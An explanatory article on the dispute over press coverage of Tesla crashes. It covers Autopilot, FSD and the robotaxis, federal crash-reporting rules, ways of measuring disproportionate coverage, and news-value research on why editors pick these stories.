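# Press coverage of Tesla crashes and how promises about Autopilot shape it

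## Tesla's driver-assistance systems and the dispute over crash coverage

Since 2015, Tesla, the American electric-car company run by Elon Musk, has sold cars that can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for long stretches. When one of them crashes, national news organizations often report it, even if nobody has died. Musk and many Tesla owners think this coverage is unfair, while many journalists consider it ordinary news judgment. Both sides use a minor 2018 crash in Utah as their standard example.

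On Friday 11 May 2018, a Tesla Model S ran at about 60 mph into the back of a fire department truck that had stopped at a red light in South Jordan, a suburb of Salt Lake City. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that witnesses saw no braking. The car's 28-year-old driver went to hospital with a broken bone, and the truck's driver had whiplash. Reports differ on which bone was broken. Police first said it was the right ankle, and officials then corrected this to the foot, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving automated systems. Two weeks later, Sperling (2018), drawing on the police report, again said it was the ankle in *Tesla in Autopilot Mode Accelerated Prior to Crash With Fire Truck*.

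The following Monday, Musk complained on Twitter that it was "super messed up" that a Tesla crash with a broken ankle made the front page while the roughly 40,000 people who had died on US roads in the past year got almost no coverage. He added that it was amazing the driver had escaped so lightly. At that point nobody had confirmed that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had been on. *Elon Musk criticizes media on how they report on Tesla crashes*, an article on the Tesla-focused news site Electrek, noted that several headlines had described the car only as "equipped" with it. Shortly after Musk's tweets, police announced that the driver had told them Autopilot was on and that she had been looking at her phone.

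By Sperling's account of data from the car, the Tesla had been following another vehicle at 55 mph. When that vehicle changed lanes, the Tesla sped up toward stopped traffic, reaching the 60 mph its driver had set. She had not touched the steering wheel for more than a minute and braked at the last second. According to Korosec (2018), in *A Tesla Crash In Utah Is Under Investigation By U.S. Safety Regulators*, Tesla's technicians found more than a dozen periods of hands-off driving on the same trip, and police cited the driver.

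Electrek agreed with Musk that Tesla crashes got disproportionate attention. The Truth About Cars, a car-industry site, acknowledged in *Tesla Model S Crashes While on Autopilot* that a collision with minor injuries usually gets a brief local mention at most, but argued that the use of Autopilot made this one newsworthy.

Editors also had fatal crashes in mind. The first known fatal crash with Autopilot in use took place near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A tractor-trailer turned left across a divided highway in front of a Model S travelling at 74 mph. Neither Autopilot nor the driver, Joshua Brown, braked. The car passed under the trailer, and Brown died. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

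There had been more crashes in the months before the one in Utah. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the first death of its kind, and a Tesla driver died in a crash on a California highway with Autopilot engaged. In early May, two 18-year-olds died when a Model S hit a wall in Florida and caught fire, though federal investigators did not expect Autopilot to be a focus of that case.

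### Level 2 and driverless cars

Autopilot is a Level 2 system on a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, maintains and US regulators have adopted. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, sets out the levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both at once in some circumstances, but the human driver must stay "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task".

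NHTSA classes systems at Level 3 and above as automated driving systems rather than driver assistance. A Level 3 car does all the driving in some circumstances, but the human must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no human on standby within its limits, such as certain streets or weather conditions, and the people inside are passengers. A Level 5 car would have no such limits.

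Level 2 differs from the levels above it in who has to watch the road, though the scale is easy to misread as a ranking of skill. A system that can turn left across traffic and navigate a city is still Level 2 if its maker requires a person to supervise it constantly. In South Jordan, the car was maintaining its speed and staying in its lane, and the driver was responsible for spotting the stopped truck, whether or not the car should have detected it too.

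Drivers using a Level 2 system do not bear the whole legal burden. In the preamble to its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), NHTSA describes Level 2 as an "unconventional division of responsibility" between car and driver. It warns that misuse, including a driver's overreliance on the system, may amount to a foreseeable risk and a potential safety defect. A crash can therefore involve both a negligent driver and a faulty design.

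### Autopilot, FSD (Supervised) and the robotaxis

Three Tesla products turn up in crash stories, often under the single label "self-driving".

Autopilot, Tesla's original driver-assistance system, keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed or distance from the traffic ahead, mainly on highways. Tesla changed the system's US marketing name in 2026, but the older name still appears in court cases, federal files and most of the coverage discussed here.

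FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, is the more advanced system Tesla now sells to owners. It handles city streets, junctions and turns as well as highways, and Tesla classes it as Level 2. It had 1.7 million paying users worldwide in early December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), and Tesla had begun sending version 15 to North American cars on 21 November. In China, where the system was still waiting for approval, Tesla sells it under a name that translates as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Tesla had not yet released a version that owners could use without supervision, but on its October earnings call it promised one for 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

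The robotaxi service is different because Tesla runs the fleet and passengers hail the cars. It began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars and human supervisors. By November 2026 it ran without a safety monitor in the car in seven cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Reporters count eight cities for the whole service but disagree about where the eighth is. 闫 (2026), in *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*, placed the eight in Texas, Florida and California, while 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, placed them all in Texas and Florida.

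Some of the fleet's cars are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. They cannot be Level 2 vehicles, since nobody aboard could take over the driving. In December 2026 they were carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due on the 10th, and Tesla planned to sell a small number to private buyers that month. Tesla said its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company had not made clear whether this included supervised driving. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, had passed 200 million by August.

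The person in the driver's seat of a crashed Tesla may have been driving unaided, supervising Autopilot or supervising FSD. In a robotaxi, there may have been nobody in that seat. Tesla's robotaxis did not exist for most of the years in dispute, and nearly every crash at issue involved a Level 2 system or a car that only had one installed.

### The federal agencies and what companies must report

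Two federal agencies with different powers appear in these stories. NHTSA can open a defect investigation into a whole class of vehicles and seek a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected individual crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them.

NHTSA and the NTSB both investigated the Williston crash. NHTSA looked for a defect and closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding one. Later that year, the NTSB concluded that the truck driver had failed to yield and that Brown, the Tesla driver, was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

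NHTSA also runs special crash investigations, which are easily mistaken for defect investigations. A special crash team gathers detailed evidence about the vehicle, injuries, road and safety equipment in a single crash. As Korosec explained, this team is separate from the agency's defect office, and sending it does not mean the agency has found fault with the manufacturer. NHTSA sent such a team to South Jordan, while the NTSB did not investigate the crash. The agency opens more than 100 of these investigations a year, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). Nearly 50 since 2016 have involved Teslas suspected of using driver assistance, which would be about one in twenty of the total or fewer. Defect investigations cover far more cars. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated one covering 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving,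 over how the system handles poor visibility.

A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 prompted that Reuters report. A Model 3 ran into a house and killed a woman inside, and both agencies opened investigations. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Musk again objected to the coverage, writing that a Business Insider report on the case "makes no sense".

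Since 2021, the authorities have had a more consistent source of crash information than news reports. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named companies, including Tesla and most other carmakers, to report certain crashes. For a car with a Level 2 driver-assistance system, a crash must be reported if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end and the crash meets at least one test of severity. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement. NHTSA loosened the severity tests effective 16 June 2025.

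| Level 2 crashes | May 2023 to June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Reportable | Reportable |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | Reportable | Reportable |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Reportable if involved, even if only alleged to have contributed | Reportable if a vehicle strikes them |
| Tow-away and nothing worse | Reportable | Not reportable |
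| Deadline | One day for deaths, hospital cases and vulnerable road users; five days for the rest | Five days |

The rules for automated driving systems remained stricter, and under them a crash still counts if a vehicle is towed away. The South Jordan crash would have qualified under either version of the driver-assistance rules, since the airbags went off and the driver went to hospital. A crash that left a Tesla undrivable but set off no airbag and sent nobody to hospital would have entered the federal data in May 2025, but generally not in July. Comparisons of totals across that summer need to account for the change.

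Press coverage can also affect which crashes are reported under the order. A company must report a crash once it has notice of it, and both the 2023 and the 2025 versions count media reports as a form of notice, so a crash that makes the news is harder for a manufacturer to miss. Carmakers also differ greatly in what data their vehicles transmit. On its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA cautions that a company with advanced data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. The agency does not adjust the counts for the number of cars or the miles they drive. Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 reports, but that share alone does not show that its cars crash more often. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and the narrative of a crash, which can leave outsiders unable to tell which product was in use.

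### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Musk's tweets about South Jordan, and most of the replies, mixed up three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether the coverage is disproportionate. Answering it requires comparing the number of stories about Tesla crashes with how often Teslas crash, and doing the same for other makes. Musk instead compares a single crash with a year of deaths in vehicles of every brand. His comparison shows how little attention an ordinary road death gets, but not how much coverage a Ford would have received if it had hit the same truck with its own driver assistance on.

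Counting stories can show whether Tesla crashes get more coverage than other crashes, but not whether that coverage is accurate. The headlines that called the Utah car "equipped" with Autopilot were true when they appeared, and their implication that Autopilot was in use turned out to be true as well. The same word would have been true of many Teslas whose drivers were steering unaided, but it would have misled readers about what was driving the car.

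Musk himself raised the question of whether Teslas are less safe than other cars. The same week, he claimed one death for every 320 million miles in a Tesla, compared with one for every 86 million on US roads generally. A critic immediately replied that the average American car was more than 11 years old, so the comparison favored any maker of new cars. Answering the question requires crash rates for comparable cars and drivers on comparable roads, which a news archive cannot provide because uneventful trips are not reported.

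## What "disproportionate" means and how it can be measured

Coverage is disproportionate when a brand's share of crash stories is larger than its share of the crashes, or of whatever else the comparison uses as its base. Dividing one share by the other gives the coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = brand's share of crash stories ÷ brand's share of the events compared

Disproportion can be measured by dividing a brand's share of stories by its share of events. A ratio of 1 means proportionate coverage, and a brand with 10% of the stories and 5% of the events has a ratio of 2. It is hard to agree on which share to divide by, and for Tesla the options range from about 1% to about 85%.

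### Tesla's share of cars and of crashes

Tesla is a fairly small brand in the American market. It sold 589,160 cars in the US in 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book's *EV Sales Crashed as 2025 Ended*. Americans registered 16.2 million new vehicles that year, according to Experian's *Automotive Market Trends Report Q4 2025*, so Tesla had about 3.6% of the market. Howard (2026), in *Automotive Market Trends Report Q2 2026*, put its share of new registrations at 2.8% for the first quarter of 2026. Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026) estimated that buyers took 262,649 electric cars in the third quarter, about 6.4% of all new vehicles. Tesla sold 144,094 of them, according to 金融界's *特斯拉2026年第三季度美国电动汽车销量达14.4万辆，超越其他品牌总和* (2026), a Chinese report of the same Cox data. That works out to 3.5% of new vehicles.

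Tesla's share of the cars on the road is smaller still, because many of them date from years when Tesla sold very few. Howard counted 299.9 million light vehicles in the US at the end of June 2026, of which 6.2 million, or almost 2.1%, were electric. Skelton and Dwyer of the US Energy Information Administration give a similar figure, 2%, for 2024. Every Tesla is electric, so Tesla's share can't exceed 2.1% and is probably well below it. According to Kelley Blue Book, Tesla had 75% of the US electric market in 2021 and about half in 2025. If its share of the electric cars on the road is between those two figures, Teslas make up 1.0% to 1.6% of the fleet.

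Teslas' share of the fleet can be used to set a rough limit on their share of the cars in fatal crashes of all kinds. Even if Teslas were in fatal crashes at twice the rate of the average car, they would make up no more than 4.2% of the cars involved.

The result is very different when only crashes with driver assistance are counted. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation last updated in October 2026, puts Tesla's share at roughly 85% of the Level 2 reports that companies have filed under the Standing General Order, or nearly 4,000 crashes.

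Suppose a researcher collects 100 national news stories about car crashes and finds that 60 concern Teslas. The 60 is an invented number that only illustrates how each base changes the ratio.

| Base of the comparison | Tesla's share | Coverage ratio if 60 of 100 stories concern Tesla (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| New cars sold, third quarter of 2026 | 3.5% | 17 |
| Cars on the road, June 2026 | Below 2.1% | Above 28 |
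| Cars in fatal crashes | Below 4.2%, if Teslas have at most twice the average rate | Above 14 |
| Miles driven with assistance on | Not in the federal reports | Unknown |
| Reported Level 2 crashes | About 85% | 0.7 |

The same stack of stories is seventeen times too large by sales, and about 30% too small by reported Level 2 crashes.

Neither base is neutral, because each suits a different argument about the coverage. Musk complained that ordinary road deaths go unnoticed. That complaint is about all cars, so its natural base is the fleet or the fatal crashes. An editor who thinks the automation makes Tesla crashes newsworthy would choose the Level 2 reports. But then the count should include only stories about Level 2 crashes, and many Tesla stories are about other crashes. A count of all Tesla crash stories would include coverage of the Model S that hit a wall in Florida in May 2018,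 although investigators did not expect Autopilot to be a focus of that case.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 stories in the invented sample concern crashes with driver assistance engaged, and that 45 of those 50 are about Teslas. Tesla then has 90% of these stories against 85% of the reports, a ratio of 1.06. The other 50 stories concern ordinary crashes, and 15 of them are about Teslas. That is 30% of the stories against less than 2.1% of the fleet, a ratio above 14. On these numbers, the editor is right about the assisted crashes and Musk is right about the ordinary ones, but the total of 60 Tesla stories doesn't show this.

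### Why 85% of the reports is not a crash rate

Calculating a crash rate from the 85% would require mileage figures, which companies do not have to give NHTSA. Electrek believes that Tesla drivers cover more assisted miles than those of any other carmaker, so it accepts that a high number of crashes is not necessarily a problem, though it finds the monthly growth in reports worrying. It gives no mileage figure, and without one the 85% is consistent with very different crash rates. If Tesla drivers accounted for 85% of all assisted miles, their reported crash rate would be the same as everyone else's. With 95% of the miles, their rate would be less than a third of the others', and with 60% it would be nearly four times as high as the others'.

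The count also overrepresents Tesla because its cars automatically send the company crash data through links known as telematics. When NHTSA first released data under the order, it named telematics as the source companies cited most often, with consumer complaints second for Level 2 systems. A carmaker that relies on complaints learns of a crash only if the owner gets in touch, and learns that assistance was on only if the owner mentions it.

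A manufacturer can take weeks to learn of even a fatal crash. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, which draws on an NTSB investigation, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, when NTSB investigators contacted the company after a month. Ford collected data from its cars but had not designed those programs to transmit crash information. A manufacturer may never learn of a less serious crash, such as one that set off an airbag but hurt nobody.

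Underreporting by other companies could account for a good deal of Tesla's 85% share of reported crashes, but it would have to be extreme to bring that figure anywhere near Tesla's share of sales. If Tesla reports every crash it should and the other makers miss half of theirs, Tesla's true share is about 74%. If the others miss three-quarters, it falls to about 59%, and the 60 hypothetical stories become almost exactly proportionate.

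Tesla's reporting may have gaps too. Electrek notes that NHTSA is investigating how Tesla reports its crashes, and describes a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, that was missing from the federal data until a later release. There are no other national records to check the data against. In April, IIHS (2026), a road-safety institute funded by US insurers, described the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

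Small batches of data are even less reliable. Krisher (2022), in *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths*, reported for the Associated Press on the deaths in one early release. The eleventh death involved a Ford pickup, but Ford later determined that the truck did not have its driver-assistance system. Removing that death raises Tesla's share from 91% to 100%. The article warned that telematics might make Tesla's number look elevated and that the data did not show whether the technology or the driver was at fault, but the headline included neither warning.

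### The 63,167 missing stories

The best-known attempt to put a number on the imbalance concerns fires rather than crashes. The Washington Post had published a long article about Tesla fires after a Model S burned in California. CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Caught Fire, And A Dwarf Hit A Game-Winning Buzzer Beater* objected that the Post had no business giving the subject so much space. The Post's own article had included the National Fire Protection Association's figure of 189,500 highway vehicle fires in the US in 2019. CleanTechnica, a news site that favors electric cars, put the number of Tesla fires that year at nine and counted three Post stories about them. It then scaled up:

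189,500 fires ÷ 9 Tesla fires ≈ 21,055 vehicle fires for every Tesla fire

21,055.6 × 3 stories ≈ 63,167 stories

By this reasoning, the Post would have published 63,167 stories about other vehicles in 2019 if it had treated all fires equally. The site also gave a lower figure of 21,055, which assumes one Tesla story instead of three and compares a story from 2020 with fires from 2019.

CleanTechnica intended the result, 173 stories a day about burning Fords, to be absurd, and said so. It was arguing that the Post should have written less about Teslas. Readers could easily mistake the 63,167 figure for a measurement of bias.

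The calculation leaves out the number of stories the Post published about other vehicle fires. Without that number, nobody can work out Tesla's share of the fire stories, which is the numerator of the coverage ratio. The count of Tesla fires is also uncertain. CleanTechnica wrote only that there "appear to have been" nine, and such a tally could easily miss a car that burned in a garage without attracting attention. If the real number were 18, the 63,167 would fall by half.

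The deeper problem is that newspapers don't produce stories in proportion to events on any subject. One article can cover several fires, as the Post's did, and a recall can prompt an article without any new fire. A national paper has room for a limited number of stories about burning cars, however many cars burn. If it ran 100 a year in strict proportion to fires, Tesla would get one story every 210 years. For something this rare, almost any coverage is far out of proportion, so a huge ratio doesn't distinguish a newspaper biased against Tesla from one that mentioned the subject once.

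CleanTechnica still has a reasonable point, because someone who saw three stories about Tesla fires and none about petrol fires could conclude that Teslas burn more often. The site's writer had met people who believed this. But this is a claim about what readers infer, and multiplying stories by fires does not test it.

### What researchers have counted

*What Can We Learn from Fatal Automated Vehicle Crashes* (King, 2023) examined the news stories more carefully. King and colleagues at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, collected articles from local news stations about 202 fatal Tesla crashes, 155 of them in the United States, and used text-mining software to find recurring words and topics.

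Most of what they found is the ordinary language of crash reporting. The software grouped the vocabulary into three topics: how the vehicle moved, the investigation and contributing factors, and the casualties. Typical phrases were "lose control", "highway patrol" and "pronounce dead at the scene". Autopilot is not among the terms listed for any topic, although individual articles may have mentioned it. The word "fire" appeared in 30% of the articles, which struck the team enough to look into it further. King warned that heavy reporting of such details could damage the public's view of Tesla safety.

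The follow-up complicates that warning. In a separate database of 71 cases, the team found fires in 26% of fatal Tesla crashes, against 3.3% of fatal crashes of conventional vehicles in federal records. The samples differ, but 30% of articles and 26% of crashes are close enough to suggest that the local stations mentioned fires because there had been fires. (If the team drew the 71 cases from crashes that had attracted attention, the 26% would be too high.)

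The study is good evidence of how local stations describe fatal Tesla crashes, but it is no evidence of how much they write about them. It covers only Teslas, so it offers no baseline, such as coverage of Honda or Ford crashes, for judging proportion. Its percentages also imply about 210 articles for 202 crashes, or roughly one per crash, so a crash that drew a single paragraph would count about as much as one that drew a month of national headlines.

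*Tesla Dominates with Over 6,300 Mentions* (Jaušovec, 2025) compares coverage of car brands but does not count crashes. It covers 42,311 articles about electric vehicles that Slovenian media published between January 2024 and June 2025, on any subject, including prices, new models and sales figures. Of these, 23,744 referred to particular brands or models. Tesla appeared in 6,315 of those, or nearly 27%, followed by the Chinese carmaker BYD with 3,278 and Volkswagen with 1,519. About a third of the material came from aggregator sites that republish other outlets' news, which inflates the totals, though Jaušovec thought it did not necessarily change the order of the brands.

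The 27% figure doesn't carry over to American crash coverage, but the count suggests that the attention a brand gets when nothing has crashed could be another baseline for the coverage ratio. If Tesla had 27% of all articles about electric cars in some country and also 27% of the articles about electric-car crashes, its crashes would get far more coverage than its sales would predict, but no more than its share of electric-car coverage overall. To show a particular appetite for Tesla crashes, a study would have to find that Tesla's share of crash articles was higher than its overall share.

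### Local and national news

"The media" in these arguments includes both local and national outlets, which select crashes differently. Local stations and newspapers routinely report fatal crashes in their area, whatever the make, often from little more than a police statement. National outlets report very few of those crashes. Tesla's coverage ratio could therefore be close to 1 in local news and far above 1 in national news, and a combined count would not accurately describe either.

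Electrek has been matching Tesla's heavily redacted federal reports with fatal crashes in the local news, using the city, month, vehicle and time of the crash. By October 2026 it had listed nine that the public knew only as ordinary accidents, with no mention of driver assistance, although Tesla's reports recorded it as engaged. In Clute, Texas, a Model 3 left the road and hit a park pool, and police suggested a medical episode. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck rear-ended a Model 3 stopped in a live highway lane, and troopers could not explain why the car had stopped.

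These cases count against the idea that every Tesla crash becomes a sensation. But Electrek looked specifically for crashes where the reports hadn't mentioned the system, so we can't use them to estimate how common such low-key coverage is.

One of the nine also shows a problem with counting stories by keyword. When a Model X killed a motorcyclist in Moraine, Ohio, every outlet called the car "a sedan", according to Electrek, so a search of news archives for "Tesla" would miss all of those stories. Searches for other makes would miss stories in the same way, perhaps more often. If reporters name the brand when it is a Tesla but write "a car" or "a pickup" when it is not, a keyword search will exaggerate Tesla's share even where the amount of coverage is identical.

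The right base also differs by place. Tesla had 9.9% of new registrations in California in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Lost the Most Share Last Year in EV Stronghold California* (2026), compared with about 3.6% nationally. A Los Angeles station that devoted a tenth of its crash stories to Teslas would be in line with local sales, but a national network that did the same would have a ratio of nearly 3.

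National totals are also easy to inflate by accident. Krisher's article for the Associated Press, a news agency that supplies other outlets, also ran on Fortune's website. A monitoring service may count every reprint as a separate story, although only one newsroom decided to write it. A police update, a federal inquiry and a lawsuit may also each produce new articles about the same crash. To avoid both problems, a study could count the crashes that got any national coverage and, separately, the original stories about each one.

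### Comparing crashes of equal severity

None of these counts compares how many stories different brands get for equally harmful crashes. A study that did would need to start from crash records instead of news archives, so that it included crashes nobody wrote about. It could use the federal database of fatal crashes, which records the make of each vehicle. Researchers would match every Tesla crash with crashes of other makes that killed the same number of people, in the same state and year and on the same type of road, ideally in cars of similar age and price. They would then search for coverage by place, date and victims' names, so that they also found stories that mentioned only "a sedan". Finally, they would remove reprints and sort the remaining stories into local and national.

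Most importantly, the study would have to run the comparison twice, once with driver assistance engaged and once without it. If a Ford on BlueCruise got as many national stories as a Tesla on Autopilot in an equally bad crash, the automation would explain the attention. If Teslas got more stories than Fords even when both drivers were steering unaided, something about the brand would contribute to the coverage. Both could be true. The study would also have to record what police and reporters knew on the day, since an editor can't choose a crash because of its automation if nobody has mentioned automation.

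The unassisted half of this study is feasible because there are many fatal crashes. The assisted half would be much harder, because other makers have reported few crashes involving driver assistance and have probably missed some. The researchers might have only a handful of Ford crashes to compare with hundreds of Tesla crashes.

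## Why editors choose to report these crashes

Until somebody runs that study, any explanation of the coverage has to rely on less direct evidence. Media researchers have studied for sixty years why editors pick some events over others, and several journalists who write about Tesla have explained their choices in print.

### News values

A news value is any feature of an event that makes editors more likely to report it. Galtung and Ruge (1965) drew up the best-known early list in *The Structure of Foreign News*, while studying how foreign events got into Norwegian newspapers. They compared the world to many radio stations broadcasting at once, and the editor to a listener turning the dial. They derived eight factors by asking what would make the listener stop at one station, then added four that they expected to depend on culture.

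One factor, which Galtung and Ruge called frequency, largely answers Musk's complaint that 40,000 road deaths a year get almost no coverage. Frequency is the time an event takes to unfold. A murder happens between two editions of a daily paper, so the paper can tell the whole story the next day. A slow development gets reported only when it reaches some climax, such as the opening of a dam whose construction went unreported. Galtung and Ruge added that in a battle where someone dies every minute, it would make little sense to single out one killing. American road deaths have both problems. The annual total doesn't happen on any particular day, and about 110 people die on an average day, so a single death rarely stands out.

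Galtung and Ruge also proposed that an event with more of these factors is more likely to become news, and that strength in some factors can make up for the lack of others. A crash that broke one bone could then compete with a fatal one for coverage if it was strong enough in other factors.

They tested these hypotheses on coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, tested the list more broadly on 1,276 lead stories from three British newspapers and proposed ten news values of their own. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, looked for those ten in 711 lead stories from ten British papers in November 2014. They found bad news in 62% of the stories and surprise in 49%. About 31% followed up something already in the news, 30% concerned powerful people or organizations, and 20% involved celebrities. Only 7% fitted the newspaper's own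 agenda, though the researchers accepted that there might be subtler agendas they couldn't detect from the finished stories. They expanded the list to fifteen, adding conflict, striking pictures or video, and "shareability", the likelihood that people will share a story on social media.

Harcup and O'Neill's fifteen categories are so broad that almost any story fits at least one. Every fatal crash is bad news, for example, and any crash can be dramatic. They also studied only stories that editors had already chosen, so they couldn't compare them with rejected ones. Their list can show what an editor might see in a Tesla crash, but it can't prove that this is why the story ran.

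### What a Tesla crash has to offer

The most obvious reason editors report these crashes is that they are surprising. A car running into the back of a stopped truck is an ordinary accident unless the car was steering itself. Slashdot's *Should The Media Cover Tesla Accidents?* (2018), a readers' debate about the Utah crash, includes a version of the newsroom joke "man bites dog", in which Autopilot rear-ending a truck is news but a senile grandmother doing so is not.

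Coverage of Autopilot crashes has continued even though they should have become less surprising. The first fatal one was a novelty in 2016, but by 2026 federal files held thousands of reports of Level 2 crashes involving Teslas. One explanation comes from Galtung and Ruge, who argued that once a subject has made headlines, it stays news for some time even when later events are much smaller, partly because audiences now know the story and partly because dropping it would make the earlier attention look unjustified.

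The Utah crash came in the middle of a story like that. By April 2018 Tesla was publicly arguing with the NTSB over the previous month's fatal crash in California. According to a Fortune timeline (2018), Tesla accused the agency of breaking its own rules by repeatedly giving the media incomplete information, and said it would complain to Congress. Musk then argued on CBS that the NTSB took too long to release its findings. When a Model S hit a fire department truck four weeks later, reporters already had background and contacts, and the dispute was still open, so a crash that caused a broken ankle was enough to renew coverage.

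Musk adds two more news values, celebrity and power. SlashGear's *There's A Reason You've Never Seen A Tesla TV Commercial* puts his following on X, the social network he owns, at over 200 million people. Fortune illustrated Condon's (2026) Associated Press article on the fatal Katy crash with a photograph of Musk at a state banquet in Beijing for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Musk had no personal part in the crash, but the choice fits Galtung and Ruge's argument that news focuses on named people over structures, partly because a person is easier to photograph. Few readers could name the head of Hyundai, and a picture of that person would add little to a story about a crashed Hyundai.

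Tesla's replies are also news. After the Katy crash, the company did not answer a request for comment, according to InnovationMap, but its head of AI software said on X that the driver had overridden the system. This gave reporters who had written about the crash on Monday a dispute to cover as well.

Pictures also make a crash easier to report. The photograph of the Utah collision that Fortune (2018) used came from the South Jordan police, so news organizations could illustrate the story without sending anyone to Utah. A good image can get a crash covered even when nobody was hurt and no automation was involved. CleanTechnica (2026) described a man in New Canaan, Connecticut, who pressed the accelerator by mistake while parking his Tesla and shot backwards through a fence and several trees into a community swimming pool. He was unhurt, and the writer thought Tesla was probably not at fault.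 A lifeguard told the story to both a New York television station and The Guardian. Any car in a swimming pool would make a good picture, so it is hard to say how much the brand mattered.

An official investigation makes a reporter's job easier, although no list of news values has an entry for one. Harcup and O'Neill describe four values that the media scholar Allan Bell added to the 1965 list, and two of them fit well. Newsrooms favor events they can schedule and stories that arrive partly written, as a press release does. A federal agency that opens an inquiry provides a date, a spokesman and a quotable statement, and it does so again when it publishes preliminary and final findings.

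Press attention and investigations can also prompt each other. In April 2021, two men died near Houston when a Model S hit a tree and burned. The Herald in Zimbabwe ran a column about the crash, *Why Tesla crashes get so much attention*, as did eBusiness Weekly. Both credit Bloomberg, and the column ends by recommending a Lamborghini review by "our colleague" Hannah Elliott, Bloomberg's car critic, so it almost certainly began as a Bloomberg newsletter. According to the column, reporters asked NHTSA and the NTSB whether they would send investigators, and both said the following Monday that they would. The agencies may well have gone anyway, but editors who treat a federal inquiry as independent proof that a crash matters may overlook that the press sometimes asks for the inquiry first.

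Financial newsrooms also report these crashes because they can matter to investors. Tesla shares fell by as much as 6.5% on the Monday after the Houston crash, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's fiery crash adds to drag on already wobbly EV stocks* (2021). The article attributed part of the fall to wider pessimism about electric-car makers, so nobody can say how much the crash cost shareholders. But investors who expect Tesla to make its money from automated driving have reason to care about a software failure. InnovationMap made this connection in 2026 when it discussed the Katy crash alongside Musk's plans for robotaxis. This reason applies only if the software was involved, which reporters usually don't know on the first day.

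### The reasons journalists give

Jalopnik, an American car site, has twice answered readers who object to its Tesla coverage. Its article *The Problem Isn't Media Coverage Of Semi-Autonomous Car Crashes* (2018), published days after the Utah crash, argued that nobody had yet shown this technology to be safer than human drivers. The article cited University of Michigan researchers who thought consumers would want 80% confidence that driverless cars were 90% safer than human drivers, and estimated that proving this would take 11 billion miles. Tesla's cars had driven nowhere near that distance. Jalopnik thought that until they did, reporters had a duty to examine how the systems performed on real roads.

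The argument has some merit because a single crash can reveal a type of failure, such as the Utah car's acceleration towards stopped traffic, even though it can't establish a crash rate. Another newsroom gave a similar reason that week in an article now held in the AI Incident Database. It said Tesla was testing unproven technology on real people, so somebody should keep a tally of accidents and deaths.

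Jalopnik also conceded that not every Tesla crash or fire is news, a point its critics tend to overlook. It considered the Utah crash newsworthy once the driver had told police about Autopilot and her phone. Earlier headlines were based only on the make of the car, so they don't meet that standard.

Three years later, Jalopnik's *Why We Write About Tesla Crashes* (2021) defended coverage of the Houston crash. It argued mainly that people understand why most conventional cars crash, and that the site also covers conventional crashes when people don't understand them or when a design decision kills someone. Its example was a Jeep with a confusing gear selector that killed the actor Anton Yelchin. The example is weaker than it looks, because Yelchin was famous from the *Star Trek* films and his death would have made the news whatever the cause.

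The article said that Jalopnik would write "as rigorously" about Volkswagen, Toyota or General Motors if they released a semi-autonomous system in the same unfinished state. This claim is more useful because someone could check it. A reader in the Slashdot debate had already proposed checking whether reporters cover crashes involving Nissan's ProPilot and General Motors' Super Cruise as often as those involving Autopilot.

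Jalopnik gave another reason, unrelated to engineering. Tesla's fans defend the company with an intensity unusual among car owners, and the site found this interesting in itself. Crash reports draw angry comments, which become part of the next story, so attention can grow without any new information about the cars. This reason fits poorly with the public-service argument, since arguing about a crash doesn't make it more instructive.

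The Houston crash turned out to be a poor basis for the case. Police had said they were certain that nobody was in the driver's seat, and Jalopnik reasoned that Autopilot had probably been on. The NTSB later concluded that the owner had been in the driver's seat. Reporters couldn't have known that in April 2021, and they can normally rely on a constable's firm statement. But Galtung and Ruge had warned that editors take in an event more easily when it matches what they expect, and a Tesla with nobody driving it matched expectations very well.

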